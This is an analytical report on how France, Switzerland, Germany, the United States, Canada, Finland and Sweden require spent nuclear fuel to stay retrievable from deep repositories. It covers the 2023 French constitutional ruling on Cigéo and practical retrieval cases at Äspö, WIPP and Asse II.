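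The 2016 law also had a local origin, as its sponsors, Gérard Longuet and Christian Namy, were senators for Meuse. Raison (2016), who reported on their bill for a Senate committee, wrote that it was meant to give the project the legislative authorisation it needed to go ahead. A report to the National Assembly that year made the ethical case for reversibility, arguing that descendants could manage the waste differently if someone found another technique, and would otherwise be free to leave it where it was.

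The political and ethical reasons for reversibility are hard to separate, because it let members of parliament support a repository without telling their constituents that the decision was final, and the ethical argument also supported it. The promise of reversibility does not seem to have won over opponents. Protesters disrupted the public debate on Cigéo in 2013, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026), a timeline on an anti-nuclear website. This fits the NEA's suspicion that people want a say in the decisions more than they want an easy way to get waste out, because a reversible design gives protesters no greater say.

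### The constitutional decision of 2023

In July 2022 the government declared Cigéo to be of public utility, a legal step towards acquiring the land. The association Meuse nature environnement, 31 other associations and trade unions, and 29 individuals asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to annul the decree. They also argued that the law on reversibility was unconstitutional because it did not guarantee reversibility beyond 100 years. They said later generations would then be unable to reverse the decision, even if the repository irreparably damaged the environment, and water in particular.

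The Conseil d'État thought the question was new and referred it to the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, including its Environmental Charter. Article 1 of the Charter gives everyone the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health, and the preamble states that present choices must not compromise future generations' ability to meet their needs.

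In *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel for the first time read these two provisions together as imposing a duty on Parliament. When Parliament adopts measures that could do serious and lasting harm to the environment, it must ensure they do not compromise later generations' ability to meet their needs, and must preserve those generations' freedom of choice. The applicants had asked for new constitutional principles of solidarity and fraternity between generations, but the judges adopted neither and relied on Article 1.

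The judges then accepted that burying radioactive waste was a measure of this kind, given how dangerous and long-lasting the waste is. It could still be constitutional if it served an aim of sufficient weight and was proportionate to that aim. They found from the parliamentary record that lawmakers aimed to protect people and the environment from the spread of radioactive substances in the long term, and to avoid leaving the whole burden of managing the waste to future generations. They declined to consider whether another method would have served as well, holding it enough that deep disposal was not manifestly unsuitable given current scientific knowledge.

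On proportionality, the judges considered the law's safeguards, including the staged procedure, the 100-year minimum, the pilot phase with its retrieval trials, the public's part in the operating plan, and the requirement that a law authorize closure of the repository. They found that together these were sufficient and upheld the provisions. The Conseil d'État, which had jurisdiction over the decree but not the law, then ruled on the decree. In *Storage of radioactive waste*, it confirmed that the project was in the public interest, and its press release stated that Cigéo respected the legal requirement of reversibility.

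The decision is important for later generations' legal position, but it does not make retrieval a right. Parliament must take their freedom of choice into account, and 100 years of reversibility plus a vote on closure satisfied that duty. The judges did not have to decide whether a repository with no reversibility period would breach it. A French government that wanted to copy the Finnish repeal would probably face that question.

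### Critics who call the reversibility nominal

The applicants' main complaint was that reversibility ends, and the law does not guarantee it after closure. But 100 years is a minimum, and the repository stays open until Parliament votes to seal it, so a Parliament in the 22nd century could decide to wait. The law's definition of closure also includes any works needed to permit later intervention if the repository threatens people or the environment.

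Waiting, however, would have the drawbacks of any open repository, and they would grow over time. The applicants' position leads either to keeping Cigéo open indefinitely, as a store that needs constant care, or to requiring that sealed waste stay easy to retrieve, which nobody has shown how to do in clay without weakening the seals. The Dutch environmental groups discussed earlier reached the first conclusion and admitted that they could not make it safe. The critics have identified a real limit of the law but haven't offered a way around it that keeps the repository passively safe.

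Their other complaints are stronger, because they concern the period when reversibility is supposed to apply. In February 2026 a group at the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour argued that the legal notion of reversibility is too vague for a judge to enforce, because it gives a court no objective criteria for deciding whether a repository is still reversible. The group thinks this may be why the judges reviewed the law so lightly in 2023. The law is indeed vague, at least for the time after the pilot phase. It sets no maximum cost for retrieving a package, no time limit for doing so and no number of packages that Andra must be able to retrieve.

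The environmental code article that requires reversibility does not specify who would pay to retrieve packages, so a later generation might have to take the waste back at its own expense. Söderberg thought this was fair in Sweden for retrieval long after closure. This arrangement is harder to defend during the pilot phase and the decades after it, when the power companies that produced the waste may still exist and the state has told people nearby that it can reverse the decision.

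ANCCLI, the national association of the local committees that monitor nuclear sites, recommended pluralist decision-making in *La réversibilité et la récupérabilité* (2017). Under the law, the public has a part in the operating plan and local authorities give their opinion, but the government, the safety authority and Parliament make the decisions. Anyone who values reversibility because it keeps the choice open will care as much about who makes that choice as about the steel lining.

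### Licensing in 2026

Parliament moved the 2006 timetable's target for the creation licence application from 2015 to 2018, but Andra did not apply until January 2023. The public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions, of which 1,528 were in favour and 1,548 against, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*. Because contributors chose to take part, the near tie is weak evidence of opinion in the country or even in Meuse.

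Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) reported on 14 September that the commission that ran the inquiry had given a favourable opinion with two reservations, both about reversibility. It wants the five-yearly reviews to go to Parliament, and the pilot phase to be limited to 6,000 packages and a restricted area underground. The law sets no limit on the number of packages in the pilot phase, and setting one would limit how many Andra might have to take out if the trials went badly. The commission also recommended that work on long-term storage continue as an alternative. Opponents rejected its claim that the project's democratic and legal legitimacy is beyond dispute.

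By October 2026 the government had not issued the creation decree. It still has to submit a draft to the safety authority (called ASNR since a 2025 merger) and then to the Conseil d'État. La Gazette France expects the decree in 2027, and local businesses hope it will come before that year's presidential election. According to nuclear-news, partial operation will start in 2050, 25 years later than Parliament planned in 2006. If the government counts the 100-year minimum from then, Cigéo will have to stay reversible until at least 2150.

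## Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Canada: how long retrieval must stay possible

French law requires reversibility for at least 100 years and leaves a future Parliament to decide when it ends. Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Canada also promise to keep the waste retrievable, but they define the period differently. In Switzerland it ends when the repository is closed, and in Germany when decommissioning begins. The American rule sets it at 50 years from the placement of the first package, while Canada leaves the end date to the people alive when the question arises. By late 2026 none of the four had begun building a deep repository for spent fuel, so none has yet had to keep its promise.

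### Switzerland: an observation phase and a pilot repository

Under the Swiss nuclear energy act (Bundesversammlung, *Kernenergiegesetz*, 2003), the ministry can grant a repository an operating licence only if the operator could take the waste out *ohne grossen Aufwand*, without great effort, at any time until closure. Once the last package is in place, an observation phase begins, during which the owner monitors the repository and the waste must remain retrievable to the same standard. The owner proposes how long this phase should last, and the ministry decides and can extend it. The rules on the observation phase do not specify a number of years.

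The *Kernenergieverordnung*, the ordinance that implements the Act, requires the owner to build a pilot repository beside the main one so that people can see what is happening to the waste. The pilot repository holds a small but representative amount of waste in comparable rock, with the same construction and backfill as the main repository, but water must not be able to pass between the two. The owner monitors the waste, the backfill and the rock there until the observation phase ends. The results must be transferable to the main repository, and the government uses them when deciding on closure.

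A few decades of measurements could reveal fast corrosion but not slow corrosion, as with sampling canisters in Sweden. They might also show whether the clay takes up water as expected. Instruments and cables can open paths through the barriers, which is presumably one reason the pilot repository is kept separate. At closure, the owner must make the pilot repository safe for the long term.

Before the repository opens, the owner must also demonstrate in trials that the retrieval technique works, including how to remove the backfill. In France, these trials come later, in the pilot phase.

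In Switzerland, the owner must backfill the disposal tunnels after emplacing the waste packages, in a way that guarantees long-term safety and still allows retrieval without great effort. The ordinance does not rank these two aims. During the observation phase, the packages would lie behind backfill while the access tunnels stayed open, much as in a KBS-3 repository before closure.

The Act does not list reasons for retrieval. Recovering the fuel for its energy is an unlikely one, because the Act bans reprocessing except for research. Safety is an implied reason. The government orders closure only if lasting protection is assured, so bad results from the pilot repository would leave it to choose between waiting, repairing the main repository and emptying it. Nagra's *Geologische Tiefenlager für radioaktive Abfälle* (2022), a leaflet from the company that plans the repository, calls retrieval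 for safety reasons unlikely because the design will have large safety margins.

The Act is less clear about who would pay for retrieval. Plant operators must dispose of their waste at their own expense, and if they fail to, the federal government does it with money from a disposal fund. But the operators have fulfilled their duty once the waste is in the repository and the money for the observation phase and a possible closure is secured. These conditions do not mention retrieval. If the ministry ordered it 30 years into the observation phase, the operators could argue that they had already met their obligations under the Act.

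The duty to keep the waste retrievable ends at closure. The government can order monitoring for a further limited period, and then declares that the repository no longer falls under nuclear energy law. From then on, the federal government counts as the operator for liability purposes and must ensure that records and knowledge of the site are preserved. It may also continue to monitor the environment.

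In November 2024 Nagra applied for a general licence for a site at Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich. The government decides on the application, parliament must approve the decision, and opponents can then demand a referendum. The government had not decided by late 2026. Nagra does not expect to dispose of any waste before about 2050.

### Germany: operation, then 500 years

German law distinguishes *Rückholung*, the planned removal of packages during operation, from *Bergung* (usually translated as recovery), which is unplanned removal. English speakers often use one word for both. The federal environment ministry's ordinance *Verordnung über Sicherheitsanforderungen an die Endlagerung hochradioaktiver Abfälle* (2020) sets separate rules for each.

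Packages must be retrievable until decommissioning begins, which is somewhat before closure. Planners must ensure that retrieval would not take disproportionately more time and technical effort than emplacement. The operator must keep the necessary equipment ready throughout operation and, before accepting any waste, must show in a trial run with non-radioactive packages that it works.

From then on, recovery must remain possible during decommissioning and for 500 years after the planned date of closure. The ordinance does not oblige anyone to keep a shaft open or a crew on call for this. Provisions for recovery are sufficient if, in the expected course of events, three things hold for the whole 500 years:

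- people can find and identify each package
- the packages are strong enough to handle whole
- handling them would not be expected to release radioactive aerosols

The operator must also compile full records of the mine, the contents and position of every package, and how planners expected the repository to develop. At least two organisations in different places must keep these records available and readable for as long as possible.

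Germany therefore requires a durable container in a known position after closure, which costs nothing more until somebody retrieves the waste. The ordinance also requires a wider margin against an accidental chain reaction for those 500 years than for later times. That would also protect a recovery crew, though the ordinance does not give this as the reason.

The 500-year recovery period is a very small part of the million years that the safety case has to cover. About 99 per cent of the plutonium-239 would remain at the end of it. Most of the penetrating radiation would be gone, because caesium-137 and strontium-90, which have half-lives of about 30 years, would have fallen to roughly a hundred-thousandth of their original amounts. The packages would therefore be much easier to handle, both for a legitimate crew and for a thief.

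Neither rule may endanger long-term safety, which takes priority throughout the ordinance. The operator must excavate each part of the mine, fill it with waste, backfill it and seal it off from the rest without delay, so retrieving a package would usually require digging. The operator must also have the staff and equipment at all times to put the repository into a passively safe state. This requirement addresses the fear that war or economic collapse could leave a half-finished repository with its shafts open. Germany's position on how quickly to seal in the waste is therefore nearly the same as that of Finland and Sweden.

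The ordinance does not specify what would trigger retrieval or recovery, or who would pay for it. In 2017 the nuclear companies paid about 24 billion euros into a public fund, and in return the federal government took over responsibility for storing and disposing of their waste. The government would therefore be responsible for retrieval while the repository is operating, and whatever state exists in the year 2500 would be responsible for recovery then.

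German planners used to design repositories without regard to later access. They changed course partly to make a repository more acceptable to the public and partly because of Asse II, a former salt mine from which the government now has to retrieve waste. *Einschluss oder Zugriff* ("containment or access") describes these as conflicting aims that must be weighed against each other. Germany decided to allow only as much access as a sealed repository permits.

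Germany had not chosen a repository site by late 2026. Its site selection law set a target of 2031, but the federal company in charge said in 2022 that the choice could take until 2046 or even 2068. The selection procedure is reversible, so officials can go back a step if a region proves unsuitable.

### The United States: a design period of 50 years

The U.S. Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 is the only one of these four sets of rules that lists reasons for retrieval. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires that spent fuel be removable from a repository for any reason related to public health and safety or the environment, or to recover its economically valuable contents. The Secretary of Energy specifies how long removal must remain possible, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve that period before construction.

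The Commission's rule for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the site that Congress chose in 1987, is more specific. The operator must be able to start retrieving any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after the first emplacement, unless the Commission sets a different period (eCFR, *Performance objectives for the geologic repository operations area through permanent closure*). The NRC's general rule for other American repositories sets the same 50-year period.

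The 50 years are a design requirement rather than a waiting period like the French 100, and the Commission can allow the operator to backfill tunnels or close the whole repository earlier. The option of retrieval is meant to last until the Commission has reviewed the results of the operator's completed performance confirmation programme, a set of tests and measurements to check that the repository behaves as the licence assumed. This review is a hold point in the NEA's sense, with retrieval available if the results are bad.

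The rule also defines a reasonable schedule for retrieval as about the time it takes to build the repository and emplace the waste. If those took 40 years together, an operator who began retrieval in year 50 would finish in about year 90, and the tunnels would have to remain usable until then. The 50-year period starts when the first package is emplaced, so access to a package emplaced in year 30 would be guaranteed for only 20 years. The rule sets no limit on the cost of retrieval.

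The geology at Yucca Mountain makes access easier than in Sweden or Finland. The Department of Energy planned to lay the packages in ventilated tunnels above the water table and not to backfill the tunnels, so crews could have removed packages by reversing the steps used to put them in place.

The section on retrieval does not specify who would pay for it. But the Secretary of Energy takes title to the fuel on accepting it for the repository, so the federal government would own any retrieved fuel. This settles the question of ownership that the Swedish Council worried about, at least for as long as the federal government exists. Power companies paid a levy on nuclear electricity for disposal until 2014, when the government stopped collecting it.

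After closure, the Secretary must continue to oversee Yucca Mountain and prevent any activity that could breach the barriers or increase people's exposure to radiation, but need not keep the waste retrievable. In 1992 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether it was reasonable to assume that such oversight could work. The Academy answered in 1995 that it was not reasonable, the same judgement about future institutions that led Finland and Sweden to passive safety.

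The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, and the Obama administration abandoned the project soon afterwards. Congress has not funded it since, but it has not changed the law that names the site either. The rule therefore still applied in 2026, although nobody was building the repository.

### Canada: until a future society decides

Canada's promise comes from a plan called Adaptive Phased Management. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which the fuel's owners set up, proposed it in 2005, and the government adopted it in 2007. According to the Canadian nuclear regulator, the CNSC, the plan keeps retrieval possible for an extended period, until a future society decides on final closure and how to monitor the site afterwards.

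NWMO's *Implementing Adaptive Phased Management 2023-27* states that retrievability was included at the direction of Canadians and Indigenous peoples, as part of a risk management approach that allows corrective action. The Canadian requirement is meant for correcting faults, unlike the Finnish clause of 1999, and is the clearest case of a requirement that came from public consultation.

NWMO's *Project phases* lists six phases, with extended monitoring between operation and closure. The length of the monitoring phase is uncertain. A commentary on NWMO's project description by Arts Incubator, a small Canadian website, gives about 100 years of monitoring followed by 30 years of decommissioning. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, gives about 160 years for the whole project, with about ten years of construction and operation starting in the 2040s. These figures can hardly both be right, because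 they would leave only about 20 years to emplace some 5.9 million fuel bundles. The 100 years may include decommissioning.

By either estimate, people living around the late 22nd century would make the decision to close. The commentary adds that it would depend on "society's desire" and on experience in other countries. That gives later generations a lot of freedom but no criteria, and they could postpone the choice indefinitely.

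Canada's design protects the fuel in much the same way as KBS-3. NWMO plans to put copper-coated steel containers in bentonite and fill the rooms around them, so retrieving one would again mean removing clay. The fuel's owners pay for the plan through trust funds that a 2002 law requires them to maintain. Those companies and funds may no longer exist after a century of monitoring, and the society that ordered a late retrieval would probably have to pay for it.

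NWMO chose a site in north-western Ontario in 2024, between Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. The fuel would be buried 650 to 800 metres underground. By 2026 the project had entered federal impact assessment, and licensing decisions were still several years away.

### Seven programmes compared

The table compares these four countries with Finland, Sweden and France. "Who would pay" means who would pay for retrieval, since every country has some arrangement for paying for disposal.

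| Country | Who made the promise | How long retrieval must stay possible | Who would pay | After closure | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Parliament | Until closure, which follows an observation phase | Unclear once producers have met their disposal duty | Duty ends | Licence application under review |
| Germany | Parliament and the environment ministry | Until decommissioning starts | The federal state | Recovery possible for 500 years | No site |
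| United States (Yucca Mountain) | Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Designed for a start up to 50 years after first emplacement | Probably the federal government, as owner | Oversight of the site only | Project stalled |
| Canada | NWMO, in a plan the government adopted | Until a future society decides on closure | Fuel owners fund the plan | Monitoring | Site chosen, assessment under way |
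| Finland | The government, in the decision-in-principle | No period set; Posiva's plans cover every stage | Whoever wants the fuel, in a parliamentary committee's view | No duty in the safety rules | Operating licence granted, no fuel emplaced |
| Sweden | SKB, in its own design requirements | Until closure | Reactor owners before closure | No duty | Preparatory work above ground |
| France | Parliament | Until a law authorises closure, and at least 100 years | The reversibility article does not specify | No duty | Creation decree pending |

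In most rows of the table, the duty to keep retrieval possible ends at closure or earlier, and SKB's own promise lasts as long as the Swiss legal duty. After closure, a Swiss or French repository would be about as hard to reopen as a Nordic one, so it is wrong to say that Finland and Sweden seal the fuel away while other countries keep it within reach.

The countries' standards for the effort of retrieval also differ little. Swiss law requires that retrieval be possible without great effort, the German ordinance that the effort be in proportion to that of emplacement, and the American rule that retrieval take a similar length of time. A KBS-3 repository would have a fair chance of meeting all three standards before closure, since retrieval would mostly mean digging out clay that crews had put in with comparable machines. Nobody has tested this legally, and "great effort" is open to very different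 interpretations.

The countries do differ on whether the operator must wait after placing the last package. Switzerland and Canada plan a deliberate pause with the access tunnels open, and France may have one if Cigéo fills up before its 100 years are over. Finland, Sweden and Germany intend to close without a pause. The Swedish Council rejected longer delays in 2010 because nobody can be sure how society will develop. The Swiss would reply that a pause with a pilot repository produces evidence, and that the tunnels next to the packages are already filled. That argument is reasonable for a pause of a few decades but weaker for Canada's century, because operators learn less from monitoring each year while the risk of neglect stays about the same.

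The Netherlands has chosen the longest wait before disposal. Its policy has been to keep the waste in a surface building for at least 100 years. Nobody needs retrieval technology during that time, but safety depends entirely on people.

The other difference is who set the requirement. SKB set its own and can revise it, provided that SSM accepts the design. A Swiss operator would not get an operating licence for a repository that could not be emptied. This difference matters to people living near a site, even if the engineering is much the same, but it is smaller than it looks because legal requirements can change too. Finland wrote retrievability into law and repealed it nine years later, and the American Commission can approve a different period or an early closure.

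None of these rules adequately sets out how to decide whether to retrieve the waste. The American statute lists acceptable reasons for retrieval, but the other countries have mostly not specified any. A government facing ambiguous readings from a pilot repository would have a legal guarantee that it could remove the waste but very little guidance on whether to do so.

### Duties that outlast closure

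Germany is the clearest exception to the rule that the duty to keep retrieval possible ends at closure. The United States is another, though its requirement is much looser and concerns a different kind of waste. The federal rule in FindLaw's *Assurance requirements* requires planners to choose disposal systems that leave it possible to remove most of the waste for a reasonable period after disposal. In practice this applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons production. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Removal of waste* requires WIPP's operator to document that removal is feasible, with an analysis of mining the sealed repository using the technology available at the time. This is retrievability in the weak sense, and any repository that miners can reach would probably meet the requirement.

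The German test is stricter because the packages have to survive. KBS-3 should still pass it if SKB and Posiva are right about copper, because their canisters are meant to stay intact for far longer than 500 years, each has a known position, and both countries require records. If the KTH researchers are right and canisters lose their strength within a few centuries, KBS-3 would fail the German test, but it would also have failed as a repository. In either case, a 500-year recovery rule would add little beyond a duty to check the container's strength over a period the safety case already covers.

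Finland's repealed rule was the most demanding on keeping retrieval possible after closure. By STUK's interpretation, it could apply for several thousand years, while Germany's current requirement covers a fraction of that time.

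## Taking waste back: the Äspö test, a WIPP container and the Asse II mine

All the national rules on retrieval assume that crews could free a waste package and bring it to the surface, but people have rarely tried. SKB freed a full-size canister from wet clay at its Äspö laboratory, though the canister held electric heaters instead of fuel. Operators removed a container of real waste from the WIPP repository in New Mexico. The German government has committed to emptying the Asse II mine, where about 126,000 packages lie in old salt workings that water is leaking into.

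### The canister at Äspö

Wet bentonite clay holds a canister too firmly for the machine that lowered it to lift it out. According to *Canister Retrieval Test* (Eng 2008), SKB wanted to show specialists and the public that it could retrieve a canister during any phase of operation, so it had to test retrieval from saturated clay.

In the autumn of 2000, crews stacked rings of compacted bentonite in a hole 1.76 metres wide and 420 metres underground, lowered the canister into the middle and put more clay on top. They filled the gap next to the rock with clay pellets and water, and filter strips on the rock wall supplied more groundwater. In place of a backfilled tunnel, SKB covered the hole with a concrete plug and a steel lid, held down by nine cables anchored in the rock. Kristensson and Börgesson (2015) estimate in the experiment's final report, *Canister Retrieval Test*, that the clay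 ended up pushing on the plug with a force of about 8 meganewtons, roughly the weight of 800 tonnes.

Even with this help, the clay took up water slowly. The filters delivered less and less water during the first two years, probably because they had clogged or trapped air, until SKB raised the water pressure. After five years the clay beside the canister was saturated, but the clay above it was still partly dry. Real deposition holes will have no filters, so in dry rock a canister might stay easy to free for longer than in the test.

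SKB originally planned to use two holes and compare ways of freeing a canister, but it had already chosen a technique by the time of the test and used only one hole. Kalbantner and Sjöblom (2000), in *Techniques for freeing deposited canisters*, compared four ways of removing the clay, and SKB chose to wash it away with salt water. Nirvin (2007), in *Retrieval of deposited canister for spent nuclear fuel*, explains that wet bentonite is hard to cut because it is sticky and abrasive. Washing is less likely to damage the canister and still works if the canister is not exactly where the crew expects it.

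To wash out the clay, crews flood the hole with water containing 4 per cent calcium chloride until the liquid stands at least a metre above the canister. The salt breaks down the clay while three propeller mixers drive the liquid against the clay's surface. A ring-shaped nozzle, just wide enough to slide down over the canister, sucks up the slurry. Pumps send it to a centrifuge, which removes the clay so that the liquid can go back into the hole. With real fuel, the liquid would also shield the crew from radiation as long as it covered enough of the canister.

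In early 2006 researchers dug out and sampled the clay by hand down to the middle of the canister, so the washing in May only had to free the lower half. Tubes, cables and scraps of filter from the experiment kept jamming the equipment. On the best day, it ran without trouble for seven hours and removed 656 kilograms of clay.

From this, Nirvin estimated that it would take just under 180 hours to free a whole canister from 16.5 tonnes of clay, once crews had dug out the top part of the filling by other means. The estimate is plausible, since earlier full-scale trials had suggested about 210 hours, but seven hours is not much to base it on.

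The washing left up to a metre of clay around parts of the canister's base, but SKB still lifted the canister without difficulty, using the machine that had deposited it.

Opening the hole also let researchers examine the barriers. The clay still swelled as strongly as unused clay, and its other properties had changed little. It contained some copper next to the canister, and researchers found small numbers of living bacteria of the kind that make sulphide. Five years is far too short to settle the Swedish dispute over corrosion, but sensors alone would not have revealed any of this, and those inside the canister all failed in less than three years.

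### The Council's objection about heat

The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste wrote in 2010 that the test was of limited value because SKB had not heated the canister as it would be in a realistic retrieval some time before closure. SKB's own reports contradict the reading that it never heated the canister properly, but they support the reading that the canister was too cold when crews freed it.

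The heaters ran from 27 October 2000 to 11 October 2005. *Application of Flac2D to the Temperature Calculation and Approximate Damage Analysis* (Luo and Christiansson, 2011) gives the heaters' maximum power as 2,600 watts. The canister's surface reached about 100 °C, which was SKB's target. The heaters failed one after another, and by the end only four of the 36 worked and the power had fallen to 1,380 watts. Eng traced the fault to the power cables, where water had entered through damaged sheathing and caused short circuits. The heaters worked again when engineers fitted new cables.

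When SKB switched off the heaters, the clay beside the canister was at about 50 °C. SKB then waited three months for it to cool to 26 °C so that people could work in the hole. By the time crews washed out the remaining clay, the heaters had been off for seven months, apart from a short test in April.

The Council was therefore right about the retrieval itself. Nobody can switch off the heat from spent fuel, and in a real repository the neighbouring canisters would heat the rock as well. At Äspö, the only other heated hole nearby belonged to a separate experiment that began in 2003.

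Still, the heat probably matters less than the Council suggested. A canister that gives off 1,380 watts for 180 hours releases about 250 kilowatt-hours, which would warm the 300 cubic metres of slurry from one hole by less than a degree. The hot clay and rock would add heat, and reusing the liquid would warm it further. Crews would need cooling and ventilation, but the washing does not obviously depend on cold clay.

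Radiation is a more serious gap, because the test involved no radioactive material and so gave no measured doses. Kristensson and Börgesson note that SKB did not test digging out the tunnel backfill, shielding the crew, or handling clay and washing water that might be contaminated. Contamination would matter most if a canister had leaked, and a leak is one of the main reasons anyone might want to retrieve it. Washing would then spread radioactive material through a large volume of liquid before the centrifuge removed any of it. The test is good evidence that crews can retrieve an intact canister, but weak evidence about a damaged one. The Council added that a test in a vertical hole is a poor guide to retrieving canisters from horizontal ones.

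### From one canister to thousands

SKB later tackled one of the three untested matters with its Prototype Repository, 450 metres down at Äspö. The installation had all the components of a real repository, including a backfilled tunnel, and took up water from the rock without artificial wetting. *Prototype Repository* (Svemar, Johannesson and colleagues, 2016) describes how SKB opened and retrieved the outer section. Johannesson and Grahm (2011) had presented early results to a visiting NEA team, covering the excavation of the backfill and clay and the removal of one of the canisters. Like the earlier test, the installation used electric heaters, so the questions about radiation remain open.

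Finland has relied more on studies than on trials. Saanio and Raiko (1999) examined the retrievability of disposal canisters for Posiva in *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituskapseleiden palautettavuus*. Posiva concluded that year that retrieval would need little special technology, and the Äspö tests support this for intact canisters and open tunnels. SKB needed only one special piece of equipment, the washing tool, which it assembled mostly from standard pumps and mixers.

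The table gives rough estimates for larger jobs, based on Nirvin's figures for one hole. The estimates are for one set of washing equipment running day and night without a fault, and they include only the clay around the canisters.

| Canisters | Time with one set of equipment | Clay removed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 days | 16.5 tonnes | 23 MWh |
| 400 (SKB's planned first stage) | 8 years | 6,600 tonnes | 9 GWh |
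| 3,300 (Olkiluoto) | 68 years | 54,000 tonnes | 76 GWh |
| 6,000 (Forsmark) | 123 years | 99,000 tonnes | 138 GWh |

One set of equipment could free about 49 canisters a year at best, while Posiva plans to emplace up to 60. A few sets working in parallel would cut the retrieval time to a few decades, about as long as it takes to fill the repository. This would partly meet the German and American standards for retrieval. Electricity is not an obstacle either, since a large reactor produces the required 138 gigawatt-hours in about six days.

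The table omits most of the work, including digging out the tunnel backfill and bringing the canisters to the surface in shielded transport. Several thousand canisters would also need a new store, although a single canister could go to an existing one.

After closure, crews would also have to regain access from the surface. That would cost nearly as much for one canister as for a thousand, so retrieving a single canister would be extremely expensive for what it achieved.

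Few reliable figures exist for the cost of retrieval. Siltanen's 2003 literature survey for the Finnish research institute VTT, *Teknisiä ja taloudellisia näkökohtia käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituksen palautettavuudesta*, found only a few detailed calculations. Finland had only rough estimates, and the most useful figure for comparison was a Swedish calculation for 400 canisters in sealed deposition tunnels. Siltanen explained that few calculations existed because retrieval is improbable and would happen far in the future, if at all.

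That explains why nobody has calculated the cost, but it is a weak excuse for a programme that presents retrievability as an advantage. A government deciding whether to correct a fault would need to know roughly what the correction would cost. The Finnish decision-in-principle sensibly required an up-to-date estimate before construction.

Spending money to keep waste retrievable is also worthwhile only for a limited time. A European study described by CORDIS, the EU's research database, concluded that provisions for retrievability make sense for 300 years at most, whether operators keep the shafts and main galleries open or seal durable packages in a closed repository. Germany's 500-year rule exceeds that limit.

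### A container at WIPP

WIPP provides the clearest example of an early correction. In 2007 and 2008 its operators took back a container from the salt, about 700 metres underground, because its contents were not satisfactorily documented. The Council reports that the retrieval succeeded and mentions other retrievals at Dounreay in Scotland.

The problem with the WIPP container was its paperwork, and nobody had reported a leak. Paperwork matters because a repository's safety case depends on assumptions about what is in each package. If a package's records are inadequate, nobody can be confident that those assumptions hold, and there may be no good way to check once the package is in place.

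The operators could correct the problem because they found it early and knew which container it was and where to find it. WIPP had opened only in 1999, so the container had been there for at most about nine years. Salt slowly fills the spaces that miners leave, so removing the container would have been harder a few decades later.

SKB's requirement that canisters stay retrievable until closure covers this kind of error. If an inspector at Forsmark found that a welding record was false, crews might have to spend a week or so washing out clay, or longer if they had already backfilled the tunnel. That would be tedious, but nobody would need to question the whole repository unless the false record turned out to be one of hundreds.

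### Asse II

Asse II is a former salt and potash mine near Wolfenbüttel in Lower Saxony. A state research organisation took it over in the 1960s to study disposal. Between 1967 and 1978 it put about 47,000 cubic metres of low-level and intermediate-level waste there, in about 126,000 packages. None of it was spent fuel. Although officially a research site, the mine served in practice as West Germany's repository for this kind of waste.

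At first, workers stacked the drums. Later they tipped many of them down a slope from a loader and covered them with loose salt. This was quick and reduced the workers' exposure to radiation, but it damaged drums and left them in no particular order. The records were also poor. In 2009 officials raised their estimate of the plutonium in the mine to about 28 kilograms, nearly three times the earlier figure.

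Miners at Asse II had cut some chambers to within a few metres of the edge of the salt, and many of these stood empty for decades. The surrounding rock pressed in and cracks opened. Brine has been entering the mine since 1988, at roughly 12 cubic metres a day. Workers catch most of it before it reaches the waste and pump it out. In 2024 the operator reported that less was arriving at the main collection point and more was appearing further down, closer to the waste.

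In 2008 the public learned that the operator had found radioactive contamination in brine inside the mine, and the government transferred Asse to the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS). BfS compared three remedies: retrieving the waste, moving it to a deeper part of the same mine, and filling the mine with concrete. In 2010 it chose retrieval because it could not show that the waste would be safe in the long term if it stayed in the mine. In 2013 the German parliament wrote retrieval into law, but required the operator to stop if the danger to workers or the public becomes unacceptable.

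The Federal Company for Radioactive Waste Disposal (BGE) has run the Asse II mine since 2017. Its 2020 plan was to begin retrieval in 2033, after spending about 4.7 billion euros. That is roughly 37,000 euros per package before any are retrieved, though part of the money would go on keeping the mine open and stable. Retrieval would then take decades. Before it can start, BGE needs a new shaft, a plant to treat the waste, and a storage facility, which many local people do not want beside the mine. Each needs permits, so the 2033 start left little room for delay.

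BGE also has to keep each worker's dose within Germany's legal limit of 20 millisieverts a year, so it plans to send remotely controlled machines into the chambers. The total dose is hard to estimate because nobody knows what condition most of the drums are in. The machines will have to dig up contaminated salt along with the waste, which could roughly double the volume. Germany has not decided where to dispose of the waste and salt.

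The law requires retrieval, but it is still not certain, because it would take decades and the brine could become unmanageable in that time. If that happens, BGE's emergency plan is to fill the remaining cavities and flood the mine with a magnesium chloride solution, which dissolves very little of the salt. The waste would then stay where it is.

The Äspö canister was easy to retrieve because it was intact, in a known place and surrounded by stable rock. Asse lacks most of these advantages, but the project continues because the mine has an owner that accepts responsibility and a state willing to pay. A closed Nordic repository would probably have strong canisters in known places, but perhaps no company or money to dig them up.

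### Retrievability or better siting

German planners took Asse as a reason to make later repositories more accessible. The argument is that experts had considered the mine suitable, yet water was coming in ten years after the last drum arrived, and that people will make such mistakes again and should prepare for them. The operator at Asse had worked as if nobody would ever want the waste back. A rule that packages must stay retrievable until closure would have ruled out tipping drums down a slope and would probably have led to better records. The mine would still leak, but BGE would be collecting stacked drums from chambers with a reliable inventory.

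On the other view, Asse failed because it was a bad place to put waste. Water had already flooded the neighbouring Asse I mine in 1906. Miners had dug the chambers of Asse II to extract as much salt as possible, not to isolate anything. The drums were packaging that was never meant to last, and no clay surrounded them. The mine never went through the licensing procedure that Germany introduced for repositories in 1976. A regulator who insisted on a convincing case for passive safety would have rejected it, and nobody would now need to empty it. A retrievability rule could even have helped the project through by making a poor site seem an acceptable risk. NEA warns against using retrievability to justify a doubtful project in this way.

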